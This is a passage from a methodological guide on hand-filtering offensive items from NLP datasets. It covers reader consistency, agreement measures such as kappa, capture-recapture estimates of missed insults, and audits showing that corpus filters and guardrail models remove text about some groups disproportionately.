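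A single reader can quickly check their own consistency by labelling some items twice. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of which uses of a rhetorical device annoy readers, repeated 40 items from early in each annotator's batch. The repeats appeared later under new identifiers, mixed in with the other items, so the annotator labelled them again blind. At ten seconds an item, 40 repeats take about seven minutes.

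For removing insults, though, 40 randomly chosen repeats would be a poor check. If 3% of items break the rule, the repeats would include only about one offending item, and a reader who missed every insult both times would appear perfectly consistent. A better check would repeat items that the reader removed or marked "unsure", plus a sample of those that mention people.

Natural repetition in a dataset can serve the same purpose. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a collection of medieval Latin documents whose grammar a single expert labelled. The documents repeat many stock phrases, so the expert could compare 286 pairs of decisions about the same or nearly the same wording, made weeks or months apart. The expert notes that this comparison shows stability over time, not whether a second person would agree, and that stability is easiest to achieve on repeated phrases. Someone building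 a dataset with many similes on one pattern, such as "as useful as", could make a similar comparison, with the same limits.

### Whether a reader's background predicts their decisions

A builder who can't measure a reader's strictness might try to guess it from their age, sex or politics. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found that people's toxicity ratings were strongly associated with their identities and beliefs. In two online studies, participants rated posts containing anti-Black language, African American English (a dialect spoken by many Black Americans) or vulgar words. Conservative participants, and those who scored highly on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate the posts in African American English as toxic.

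A more recent analysis, *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), seems to point the other way. It examined four datasets of harmful language that include information about the annotators. In two of them, POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, and the *Measuring Hate Speech* corpus, a set of social media comments, no characteristic of the annotators had a clear effect on its own. Most of the clear effects came from features of the comments, such as how many hateful words they contained.

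An earlier team that analysed POPQUORN reported differences by annotators' background. Maurer and colleagues suggest that these differences may have disappeared in their analysis partly because their model gives each annotator a separate baseline. In the data they used, 262 people made about 13,000 ratings, or roughly 50 each. Without separate baselines, one unusually strict 60-year-old would count as about 50 pieces of evidence that 60-year-olds are strict.

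The study's method pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, so the absence of a clear effect doesn't prove that an annotator's background is irrelevant. With only 262 annotators, a modest difference between groups would also be easy to miss.

The remaining disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Maurer and colleagues found that some people react differently to particular kinds of comment. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. Across the four datasets, they report that wording and attitudes, such as whether someone considers hate speech a problem, played a strong role, though the patterns varied considerably between datasets.

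Sap and colleagues' main result is also of this kind. Suppose conservative raters score anti-Black posts one point lower than other people do, and posts in African American English one point higher. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, their average score would be the same as everyone else's, so an analysis of averages would find no effect of politics even though politics affected every rating.

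A dataset builder shouldn't infer from a reader's age or sex that they will be strict or lenient. Attitudes towards the subject of an item are a better guide, but asking a colleague to complete a questionnaire on racist beliefs is awkward, and the results may not carry over to similes. Looking at what the reader decided about each kind of item is simpler. If there is only one reader, somebody else needs to judge some of the same items for comparison.

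### An example with three readers

To see the effect of unequal readers, suppose three people split a dataset of 13,324 sentences, the size of Fig-QA before filtering, and each reads a random third. About 400 of the sentences, or 3%, break the removal rule. Reader A catches 90% of the offending sentences in their share, reader B 70% and reader C 50%. These rates are invented and aren't estimates for Fig-QA or its authors.

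| Reader | Sentences read | Offending sentences | Sensitivity | Removed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,441 | 133 | 0.9 | 120 | 13 |
| B | 4,441 | 133 | 0.7 | 93 | 40 |
| C | 4,442 | 133 | 0.5 | 67 | 67 |
| Total (rounded) | 13,324 | 400 | 0.7 | 280 | 120 |

About 120 of the 400 offending sentences stay in the dataset, and more than half of them are in reader C's share. The builder sees only the "Removed" column, where a total of 280 looks thorough, and can't tell from it that another 120 sentences should have been removed.

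If the builder kept a separate count for each reader, the gap between 120 removals and 67 would be a warning. It is too large to be luck, because a random division would rarely give any reader fewer than about 115 or more than about 150 of the 400 offending sentences. But the builder couldn't tell from the counts which reader was wrong. If only 67 sentences in each share broke the rule, reader C could have made no mistakes, while reader A deleted 53 harmless sentences.

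A sensitivity of 0.5 is plausible even for a careful person. If the newcomer in the stigma study had been right about all 100 texts, the colleague who marked 37 would have found at most 37% of them. The newcomer was probably wrong about some, but trained readers can clearly differ widely.

If one person read everything, the result would depend more on who that person was. Reader A alone would leave 40 offending sentences in the dataset, and reader C alone would leave 200. Dividing the work avoids both extremes. Liu and colleagues sensibly spread each author's share over the training, development and test portions, so a lenient reader can't decide what stays in the whole test set. But if each sentence is read only once, dividing the work doesn't reveal what anyone missed.

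The example also leaves out false alarms. A reader who wrongly removed 1% of the acceptable sentences in a share would delete 43 of them. Someone could find these mistakes fairly quickly by checking the removed sentences, but finding the missed insults means going back through the thousands of sentences the reader kept.

### When one reader is enough

Relying on one reader is reasonable when the dataset is small, the rule is narrow and written down, a mistake would do little harm, and the builder discloses that only one person judged the examples.

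With a small dataset, one person can catch some of their own lapses. Reading 300 sentences takes about 50 minutes, so the reader can reread them all a few weeks later and reconsider any decision that changed. This reduces errors from tiredness and distraction, but it won't correct a reader's blind spot about, say, jokes that depend on age.

A narrow rule leaves less room for the reader's own standard. Hakimi and colleagues first asked people a single broad question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.175. They then recruited new workers and split the question into whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. In the trial round, agreement on the combined label was 0.49. The people and the measure of agreement had also changed, so the new questions may not account for all of the difference.

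Workers agreed more about whether a comment mentioned immigrants than about whether it was negative. One person can probably be trusted to remove every sentence that names a real individual or contains a listed slur. Deciding whether a simile demeans old people takes more interpretation, so a single reader's decision about it is less reliable.

How much a reader's mistakes matter depends mainly on how people will use the data. A missed insult usually matters more in training data than in a test set. Mistaken removals matter too, especially if a strict reader deletes most of the sentences on one subject.

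*Correction as Annotation* is a good model for disclosing this arrangement. It states that one person did all the labelling and that agreement between annotators therefore can't be measured. In a sentence or two, a dataset builder can likewise state that one person read each item, which rule they applied, and whether they reread any items. Readers can then decide how far to rely on the filtering.

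By these standards, Fig-QA's approach was defensible in some respects. A few rude similes in a research dataset are a fairly minor problem, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they relied on their own judgement. But 13,324 sentences is a lot for three people to read attentively, and without a published rule, each author's personal standard may have decided which borderline insults stayed.

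## Using several readers and estimating what they missed

A second reader will catch some of what the first misses, but the two will also disagree on some items. How to handle those items depends on whether the readers are supposed to apply one rule or give their own opinions.

### One rule or a record of opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, the dataset builder writes down one view of what counts as offensive, and readers apply it whatever they think themselves. In descriptive annotation, readers give their own views and the builder records the differences. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they argue that builders should choose one deliberately. Otherwise the labels are neither a proper survey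 of people's opinions nor a consistent application of one opinion.

They tested the difference on 200 tweets with three groups of 20 people. The group with detailed guidelines for identifying hate speech had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78. The group asked whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful had 0.20, and the group with only a short definition of hate speech had 0.15. The short definition therefore produced no more agreement than asking for opinions, and an even shorter instruction like "remove anything offensive" probably wouldn't either.

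High agreement doesn't show that the guidelines are good. People can also agree because their guidelines are oversimplified or biased, as James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures.

When readers applying a prescriptive rule disagree about an item, either a reader made a mistake or the rule has a gap. The builder can correct the mistake, or amend the rule and reread the items it affects. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) argues for recording which guideline each label is based on. For a removal rule, readers could write a clause number beside each flag, which would show when two of them flagged the same simile for different reasons.

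With descriptive annotation, readers' disagreement about an item is part of the data, and deleting the item loses that information. The natural course is to release every item with all the readers' votes. Someone training a chatbot for children could then drop any item that one reader in five flagged, while someone testing models on figurative language could keep nearly everything. But this doesn't help a dataset builder who is unwilling to distribute slurs at all. Röttger and colleagues also warn that representing a population's views takes dozens or even hundreds of readers per item, which few projects can afford.

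Prescriptive annotation suits removal better because a builder has to decide whether to publish each item, and because outsiders can examine and criticise a written rule. The builder can also collect opinions on the few items that the rule doesn't settle.

### Graded ratings

Readers can also judge how offensive an item is instead of answering yes or no. In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) scored 6,000 Reddit comments from −1 (most supportive) to 1 (most offensive). They showed crowdworkers four comments at a time and asked them to pick the most and the least offensive. This is efficient because each answer settles the order of five of the six possible pairs. Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six people judged each set, so every comment received 48 judgements.

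A comment's score is the share of times people picked it as most offensive minus the share of times they picked it as least offensive. If people judged a comment 48 times, picking it as most offensive 30 times and least offensive 6 times, it would score (30 − 6) / 48 = 0.5. When Hada and colleagues split the judgements randomly into halves and scored the comments from each half, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88.

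Scores let a builder choose the cut-off later, and different users can choose different cut-offs. Comparisons also help when readers have become hardened. Someone who has read fifty vicious comments may no longer find a mild one offensive, but can still tell which of two comments is worse.

Comparisons don't always make judgements more consistent, though. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, had a small group of annotators look for language that demeans autistic people. Comparing two sentences took them twice as long as labelling with a scale and produced the lowest agreement. The two results can be reconciled because Rizvi measured agreement between individuals, while Hada and colleagues measured whether averages over many people were stable, which they can be even when individuals disagree a lot.

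Graded scores have two drawbacks for removing insults. Scoring the 10,256 sentences in Fig-QA this way would take about 123,000 judgements of four sentences each. The scores would also measure general offensiveness, as a toxicity classifier's do, rather than whether a sentence falls under the removal rule. They would be more useful for ranking the generic insults that a builder might drop from the training portion.

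### Combining two readers' decisions

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 items, 300 of which break the removal rule. Suppose also that each reader catches 70% of these 300 (a sensitivity of 0.7), wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,700, and makes mistakes independently of the other readers.

If the builder removes every item that either of two readers flags, an offending item remains only if both miss it. This rule removes 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the offending items, or 273, but also 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the acceptable ones, or about 946. If both readers must flag an item, the builder removes 0.7² = 49% of the offending items, or 147, and 0.05² = 0.25% of the acceptable ones, or about 24.

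| Rule for removal | Offending items removed | Offending items left | Acceptable items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader flags it | 210 | 90 | 485 |
| Either of two readers flags it | 273 | 27 | 946 |
| Both of two readers flag it | 147 | 153 | 24 |
| At least two of three readers flag it | 235 | 65 | 70 |
| Two readers, who discuss disputed items | 260 | 40 | 116 |

Removing whatever either reader flags deletes more than three harmless items for each offending one. Removing only what both readers flag avoids this but leaves more offending items in the dataset than one reader working alone would.

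Having the two readers discuss their disagreements is a good compromise. They disagree about 1,048 items, of which 126 break the rule and 922 don't. The last row of the table assumes an invented figure of 90% for the share they settle correctly. Discussion then misses 13 more offending items than removing everything that either reader flagged, but it keeps 830 more harmless ones. It catches 113 more offending items than requiring both flags, but it also removes 92 more harmless ones. At thirty seconds an item, the discussion takes a little under nine hours. It can't catch the 27 offending items that neither reader flagged.

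### What discussion does to readers

Discussion can also teach readers to apply a rule in the same way, although the evidence is less clear than it looks. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022) recruited eight people in Myanmar to label Burmese Facebook posts before the 2020 election. The readers worked in pairs. On each of four days, both members of a pair labelled the same 100 posts separately, then discussed their disagreements in a call with a facilitator. Average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93%.

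However, the readers also flagged far fewer posts over time, falling from about 36% in the first round to 5% in the fourth, according to the published counts. Two readers who each flag few posts will agree on most posts simply because neither flags them. At these rates, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 59% in the first round and 90% in the fourth, so most of the improvement could have come from flagging less.

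Rizvi's annotators also held discussions between rounds, and their agreement rose from below chance to moderate. Rizvi changed the labels and guidelines along the way, so the discussions may not explain the whole improvement. The annotators were less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" when they labelled in a group. Two people discussing a borderline simile might similarly remove it because neither wants to defend it. To counter this, the builder can ask whoever favours removal to name the clause that the simile breaks, and keep the simile if they can't.

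Readers should record their own decisions before talking to each other. Otherwise nobody can tell how often they disagreed, and the estimates of missed items described below won't work.

### Why kappa misleads when offending items are rare

Builders who use two readers usually report their chance-corrected agreement as Cohen's kappa:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

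The chance agreement is the product of the shares of items that each of the two readers flagged, plus the product of the shares that each didn't flag.

Nkemelu and colleagues give an example of how measuring agreement can go wrong. One reader correctly flags the only hateful post in a batch of 100, and the other flags nothing. They agree on 99% of the posts. The agreement expected by chance is (0.01 × 0) + (0.99 × 1) = 0.99, so kappa is (0.99 − 0.99) / 0.01 = 0, which means the readers agree no more often than they would by chance.

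The example is hypothetical, but the same thing happened in their own data. In the fourth round, one member of a pair flagged two posts and the other flagged none. They agreed on 98% of the posts but had a kappa of exactly 0.

Kappa also changes with the share of offending items, even if the readers' skill does not. The two readers in the 10,000-item example agree on about 90% of items but have a kappa of 0.19. If half of the items were offending, the same readers would agree on 74% of items but have a kappa of 0.45. The kappa of 0.46 between two readers in the 2026 audit, discussed in the next section, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many items each reader flagged.

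James lists Gwet's AC1 as an alternative measure that is less sensitive to rare labels. In the example with 99% agreement, AC1 would be about 0.99. This is misleading in the other direction, because one reader missed the only post that mattered.

No single number summarizes two readers' flags well, so a builder should publish four counts: items flagged by both readers, by only reader A, by only reader B, and by neither. Anyone can then calculate kappa and the share of flagged items that both readers flagged. In the 10,000-item example, this share is 171 out of 1,219, or 14%, which is much more informative about the readers than their 90% agreement.

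### Estimating what both readers missed

The same counts can give an estimate of how many offending items both readers missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later catch some more. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

Suppose reader A finds 60 offending items, reader B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. B found 30 of A's 60, which suggests that B finds about half of all offending items. If B's 50 are half of the total, the total is 100:

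> estimated total = (A's items × B's items) / items found by both = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the readers found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different items, so they missed about 20. This estimate is fairly uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 4 to 35 missed items, or 84 to 115 items in total.

False alarms have to be removed before the total is estimated. In the 10,000-item example, the two readers each flag 695 items, 171 of them in common, so applying the formula to the raw flags gives a total of about 2,800, when the correct total is 300. If someone first checks the flagged items and discards the false alarms, each reader has 210 items left, 147 of them in common, and the formula gives 300.

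A more serious problem is that readers tend to miss the same things. The formula assumes that an item A missed is no harder for B to find than one A caught, but subtle insults are hard for everybody. Imagine 200 offending similes, half of them obvious and half subtle. Each reader catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones:

- Each reader finds 90 + 20 = 110 similes.
- Both find 81 of the obvious ones and 4 of the subtle ones, or 85 in all.
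- The estimated total is (110 × 110) / 85, or about 142.
- Together they found 135, so the formula suggests that they missed about 7. They really missed 65.

The formula leaves out any kind of insult that neither reader can recognise. For example, twenty similes that depend on a stereotype unfamiliar to both readers wouldn't change the estimate. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, and a builder who gets a large one should take it seriously.

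The estimate can sometimes be too high. If A is good at spotting insults to religious groups and B at spotting insults to disabled people, they will flag few of the same items and seem to have missed more than they did. For most pairs of colleagues, shared blind spots are probably the bigger worry. James notes that similar experts can agree closely while amplifying the biases they share.

### Rereading a sample of what remains

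A simpler check is to have someone reread a random sample of the items the builder kept. If they reread 300 and find no offending ones, the builder can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all retained items are offending. If the true rate were p, the probability of finding none in 300 would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. When the reader finds no offending items, dividing 3 by the number of items reread approximates this upper limit.

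This takes less than an hour, but 1% of a dataset the size of Fig-QA is still about 100 sentences. To lower the limit to 0.1%, someone would have to reread about 3,000 items and find nothing.

Finding no offending items in a sample also doesn't show that the dataset is clean. If the builder of the 10,000-item dataset removed everything that either reader flagged, 27 offending items would remain among about 8,800. A sample of 300 would contain none of them about 40% of the time.

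The check also depends on who rereads the sample. If this person catches only 70% of offending items, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the limit at about 1.4% instead of 1%. If they miss the same kinds of insults as the original readers, the sample may look clean however many of those insults it contains. Someone who hasn't worked on the dataset and who knows different things from the first readers is therefore a better choice.

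If many sentences in a dataset are about objects, a builder can learn more by sampling only the sentences that mention people. The resulting limit applies only to those sentences, but they will contain most of the insults.

### Whom to recruit

When a sentence may insult a group, members of that group are obvious people to ask. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that group members are usually well placed to judge whether a statement is harmful, because they would bear the harm and are likely to have relevant experience.

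People from the group a post is about often judge it differently from outsiders, and not always more strictly. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Three members of the relevant group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sets disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often missed harm in posts about Asian people, but more often saw harm that members didn't in posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. Readers from these groups could therefore save some harmless sentences from deletion as well as catch insults.

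*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports only a mild tendency for people to rate hate against their own group more severely than others do, but the effect is stronger for some groups, including transgender people and older people. Crowdworkers are mostly young, so they may rate jokes about old drivers as less offensive than older people would. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that older adults can have distinct views on ageing, which a majority vote hides when few annotators are older.

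Recruiting people by background doesn't guarantee that they will draw on it. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. People recruited for relevant experience found the posts more relevant to themselves than others did, but didn't rate them as more harmful.

Some participants first talked to a chatbot about their experiences and received a written summary to consult while labelling. Their average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for those who didn't, and they agreed with each other even less. Munir and colleagues welcome this variety because they want to record different views. It would be less helpful to someone building a dataset with a single rule, and the conversation may also have led some people to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

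The lack of a difference by background doesn't necessarily contradict Suvarna and colleagues, because a group's strictness about some posts and leniency about others can cancel out in an average. Munir and colleagues also used only 30 posts, which they wrote to be as ambiguous as possible.

One member can't speak for a whole group either. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026), two autistic adults labelled 100 random sentences for language that demeans autistic people and disagreed on 52, roughly as many as if they had chosen each label by coin toss. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) reports low agreement among 110 participants about which sentences were ableist, and attributes it to the range of views within disability communities.

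### When the majority outvotes the people described

Recruiting members of a group achieves little if a majority vote then overrides them. If one older reader and two younger ones judge "Old people drive like parked cars", the younger two can outvote the older reader and keep it in the dataset. Fleisig and colleagues cite earlier work showing that combined labels match the opinions of White annotators better than those of Black annotators, because groups of annotators typically include few Black people.

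Readers are often outvoted. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. The dataset has no information about the workers' backgrounds, so this doesn't show that the majority overrode the people the posts describe. The "minority" in the title means whoever lost the vote.

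Many of these disputes wouldn't affect a removal decision. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, workers disagreed over 405 only about whether they were "hate speech" or "offensive", and a rule that removes both would settle those. A builder would have to resolve the remaining 545, which at least one worker considered normal.

Ordinary agreement scores don't show whether one group of readers is regularly outvoted. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, found that opposite differences between groups can cancel out when researchers pool ratings from several comments. They estimate that reliably linking such differences to particular groups takes up to 20 readers per item. Having 20 people read each of Fig-QA's 10,256 sentences would take about 570 hours, so this is realistic only for a small set of disputed items.

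A cheaper safeguard is to stop treating all votes as interchangeable. One option is to weight them. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* gives more weight to annotators who are autistic or have accepting attitudes towards autism. For a removal rule, it seems simpler to require a discussion before anyone can outvote a reader from the group described, whether that reader wants to remove the sentence or keep it. The written rule still decides the outcome, but the others have to hear the reader's reason first.

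### What this asks of the readers

People who check a dataset for insults against their own group have to read those insults. Muhumuza and colleagues consider it essential to pay them properly, let them opt in after a clear warning, provide mental health support, and avoid assuming that any one person represents a community. Asking people to recall their own experiences adds to the strain. Several of Munir and colleagues' participants described discrimination or religious hostility, and the researchers regard this emotional labour as a burden on the workers.

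Recruiting readers can also intrude on their privacy, since a question about religion or sexual orientation may be risky to answer. Fleisig and colleagues tested whether less personal questions, such as which kinds of websites people visited and whether they considered toxic content a problem, could help predict how offensive someone would find a text. The answers improved their model's predictions as much as demographic information did. Such answers can help a dataset builder find readers with varied views, but they don't show whether those readers include anyone from a particular group.

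A builder can reduce the amount of unpleasant reading by involving members of the targeted groups earlier, when they can comment on the draft rule and its examples. This takes an hour or two and affects every later decision. In Myanmar, Nkemelu and colleagues had local legal experts review their guidelines. The experts asked for a complete list of protected characteristics because a few examples left too much to each reader's judgement.

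Members of a group could then read only the sentences about their group that other readers disagreed on or marked "unsure", plus a random sample of those that the other readers kept. The random sample is important because outsiders won't flag an insult they don't recognise.

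## Checking which groups and subjects the removals affect

A builder can also remove harmless items by mistake, which does the most damage when many of them are about the same group. For instance, a rule meant to protect disabled people could produce a dataset in which they hardly appear. To check for this, the builder has to compare removal rates across groups and subjects. So far, researchers have made this comparison mostly for automatic filters on web text.

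### How a filter can erase the group it protects

People who describe abuse usually have to repeat some of it. "At school they said I walked like a broken toy" is a disabled person's testimony, but a hurried reader may remove it because it contains an insult about disability. The rule set out earlier allows it to stay, because the speaker demeans nobody. However, the rule also requires removing testimony that quotes a slur, which is a real drawback.

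Filters also remove text containing words that a group has reclaimed. *SLAyiNG* (2025) is a dataset of harmless examples of queer slang. The toxicity classifier used to filter Dolma, a large training corpus, flagged 7.81% of them, and a version of the HateBERT model flagged 31.16%. Examples with reclaimed slurs got the highest toxicity scores, though some other slang scored just as high. An exception for reclaimed words wouldn't please everyone. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), written by members of communities that have reclaimed such slurs, argues that attitudes to these words vary within a community and that automated moderation doesn't capture this.

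Dialect can have a similar effect. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a widely used toxicity model on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and used another model to identify the dialects, so part of the gap may reflect the tweets' content rather than their dialect.

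Sometimes the name of a group is enough to get a sentence removed. Ghimire gave the same model a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman, which scored 0.68. The sentence scored 0.90 when "Muslim" replaced "Christian". A builder who removed everything above 0.7 would lose only the sentence about the Muslim man. Anyone can run this test on a classifier or a prompt in a few minutes by writing some harmless sentences and swapping the groups.

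### Removal rates in web corpora

The best-known case is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web pages for training language models. Its builders dropped every page containing a word on a public list of "bad" words, originally used to filter a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skipped this step. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%) but 21% of the text, presumably because long pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

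The list removed many pages that the builders weren't trying to remove. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by topic, only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Among identity terms, words for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers found that 22% and 36% respectively were inoffensive or non-sexual. Several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage. Most of the removals in the sample were apparently correct, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

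Dodge and colleagues then used a model to estimate each page's dialect. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same model to count pages in both versions of C4. Their counts imply a removal rate of 37% for African American Language, their term for the dialect.

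However, they had three native speakers check 1,054 of the texts that the model had picked out. The speakers found identifiable features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts that the model gave a probability of 0.5–0.6, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The 42% is therefore a removal rate for pages that a model associates with Black Americans, and the rate for pages written by Black Americans could be quite different.

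African American Language seems to be rare in training data more because of the choice of sources than because of filtering. Deas and colleagues examined 12 corpora and found it in as few as 0.007% of documents, or 0.0009% in a corpus limited to educational text. Without the block list, its share of C4 would rise only from about 0.07% to 0.11%. Even the corpus with the highest share, which was filtered relatively little, had only 0.18%. Still, 13 of the 16 automatic filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English, so filtering usually makes the shortage worse.

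The block list also partly worked as intended. After filtering, the native speakers found fewer texts that were inappropriate or reinforced stereotypes, but they still judged 28.9% of the remaining texts inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping. These percentages are unreliable because the speakers agreed no more often than chance about which texts were stereotyping.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared several filters on the same text. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent reports tend to disclose less about filtering. For ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a strategy for removing harmful text.

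They then ran seven filters on five samples of web pages. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify in Wikidata, a public database. They grouped these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

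| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 block list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check, another classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
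| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The block list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men. Its most frequent matches were sexual words. Among Western women, the block list and the other toxicity filters removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation, although it wasn't one of the five most common occupations for Western women in the unfiltered text. A dataset builder may well want to drop that material, but a filter aimed at sexual text will also remove more mentions of women than of men, even if no one intends it to.

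The block list had little effect on women's share of all mentions in the corpus, which fell from about 21.5% to 21.2%. The two similarity filters removed far more text, and more of it about men, but they select for quality rather than harmlessness and left most of the toxic sentences in place. The study counted only people with a Wikipedia page, so it can't show what happens to sentences about anyone else, such as an unnamed deaf woman.

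### Asking readers what a removal would cost

These removal rates don't show whether people would have made the same decisions. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) put that question to two readers in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Their audit covered four filters (the C4 block list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT) and three guardrail models, which check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use (Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard).

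Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from web pages. For each one, they decided whether they would remove it, and could describe what harm might follow from keeping it and what harm might follow from removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged. The researchers sorted their explanations into categories, the largest of which were these:

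| Subject | Reason to remove | Sentences | Reason to keep | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as a commodity | 41 | Makes sex workers visible | 22 |
| Race | Racial objectification | 32 | Represents a group | 37 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Expresses a political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Mild invitation to risky behaviour | 35 | Gives practical information | 76 |
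| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence describing how doctors examine warts, but one reader wanted to keep it because removing it would deprive people with warts of useful information. The readers had more trouble with advertisements for sex work. They marked some for removal as degrading and others for keeping because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented. Asking readers about the harm of removal doesn't settle such cases, but it makes them consider a harm that an instruction to remove offensive items leaves out. A dataset builder could easily add this question for doubtful items.

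Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and a sentence that only one system flags is probably milder than one that all seven flag. The 88.5% is therefore not an estimate of how much filtered web text people would keep, and another sample could have given a much lower figure.

The study also relied on only two readers here, who agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If they were about equally strict, these figures imply that each would have removed about 80 sentences and that they agreed on removing only about 45. They would have disagreed about more than half of the sentences that at least one of them wanted to remove. Stranisci and colleagues sensibly describe this part of the study as a first pass.

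The audit also compared how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned different groups. The C4 block list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who aren't transgender). It flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. The three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

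These rates are so high because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only for sentences that at least one filter had flagged. This also makes them hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention group A and 1,000 mention group B, and a word list flags 50 sentences about each. Other filters flag 15 more sentences about group A and 50 more about group B. Among the flagged sentences, the word list's rate is then 77% for group A (50 of 65) and 50% for group B (50 of 100), even though it flags 5% of all sentences about each group.

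Something like this may explain part of the result for transgender people, since the Hatebase list and Dolma's classifier flagged them slightly less often than cisgender people. The earlier comparison of women and men doesn't have this problem, because Stranisci and Hardmeier counted all mentions.

The rates for Central America require particular caution. The block list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned the region, and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%, but Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. The two rates near 100% may come from many near-identical pages, such as advertisements, rather than from a general bias against Central Americans.

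A filter can remove too many harmless mentions of a group and still miss insults and other harmful text. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, the guardrails classified between 1.5% and 4.2% as unsafe. Much of this text involved issues the filters don't cover, such as privacy and copyright, but MD-Judge put 2,948 of the sentences in its category for toxic or unfair portrayals.

### Checking a hand-filtered dataset

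The same comparison works for a dataset that people filtered by hand, and it needs only four counts. Suppose a dataset had 10,000 items before filtering. Of these, 200 mention disability, and the readers removed 40 of them. They also removed 300 of the other 9,800 items:

> removal ratio = (40 / 200) / (300 / 9,800) = 20% / 3.06% ≈ 6.5

Items that mention disability were therefore about 6.5 times as likely to be removed. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 4.8 to 8.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

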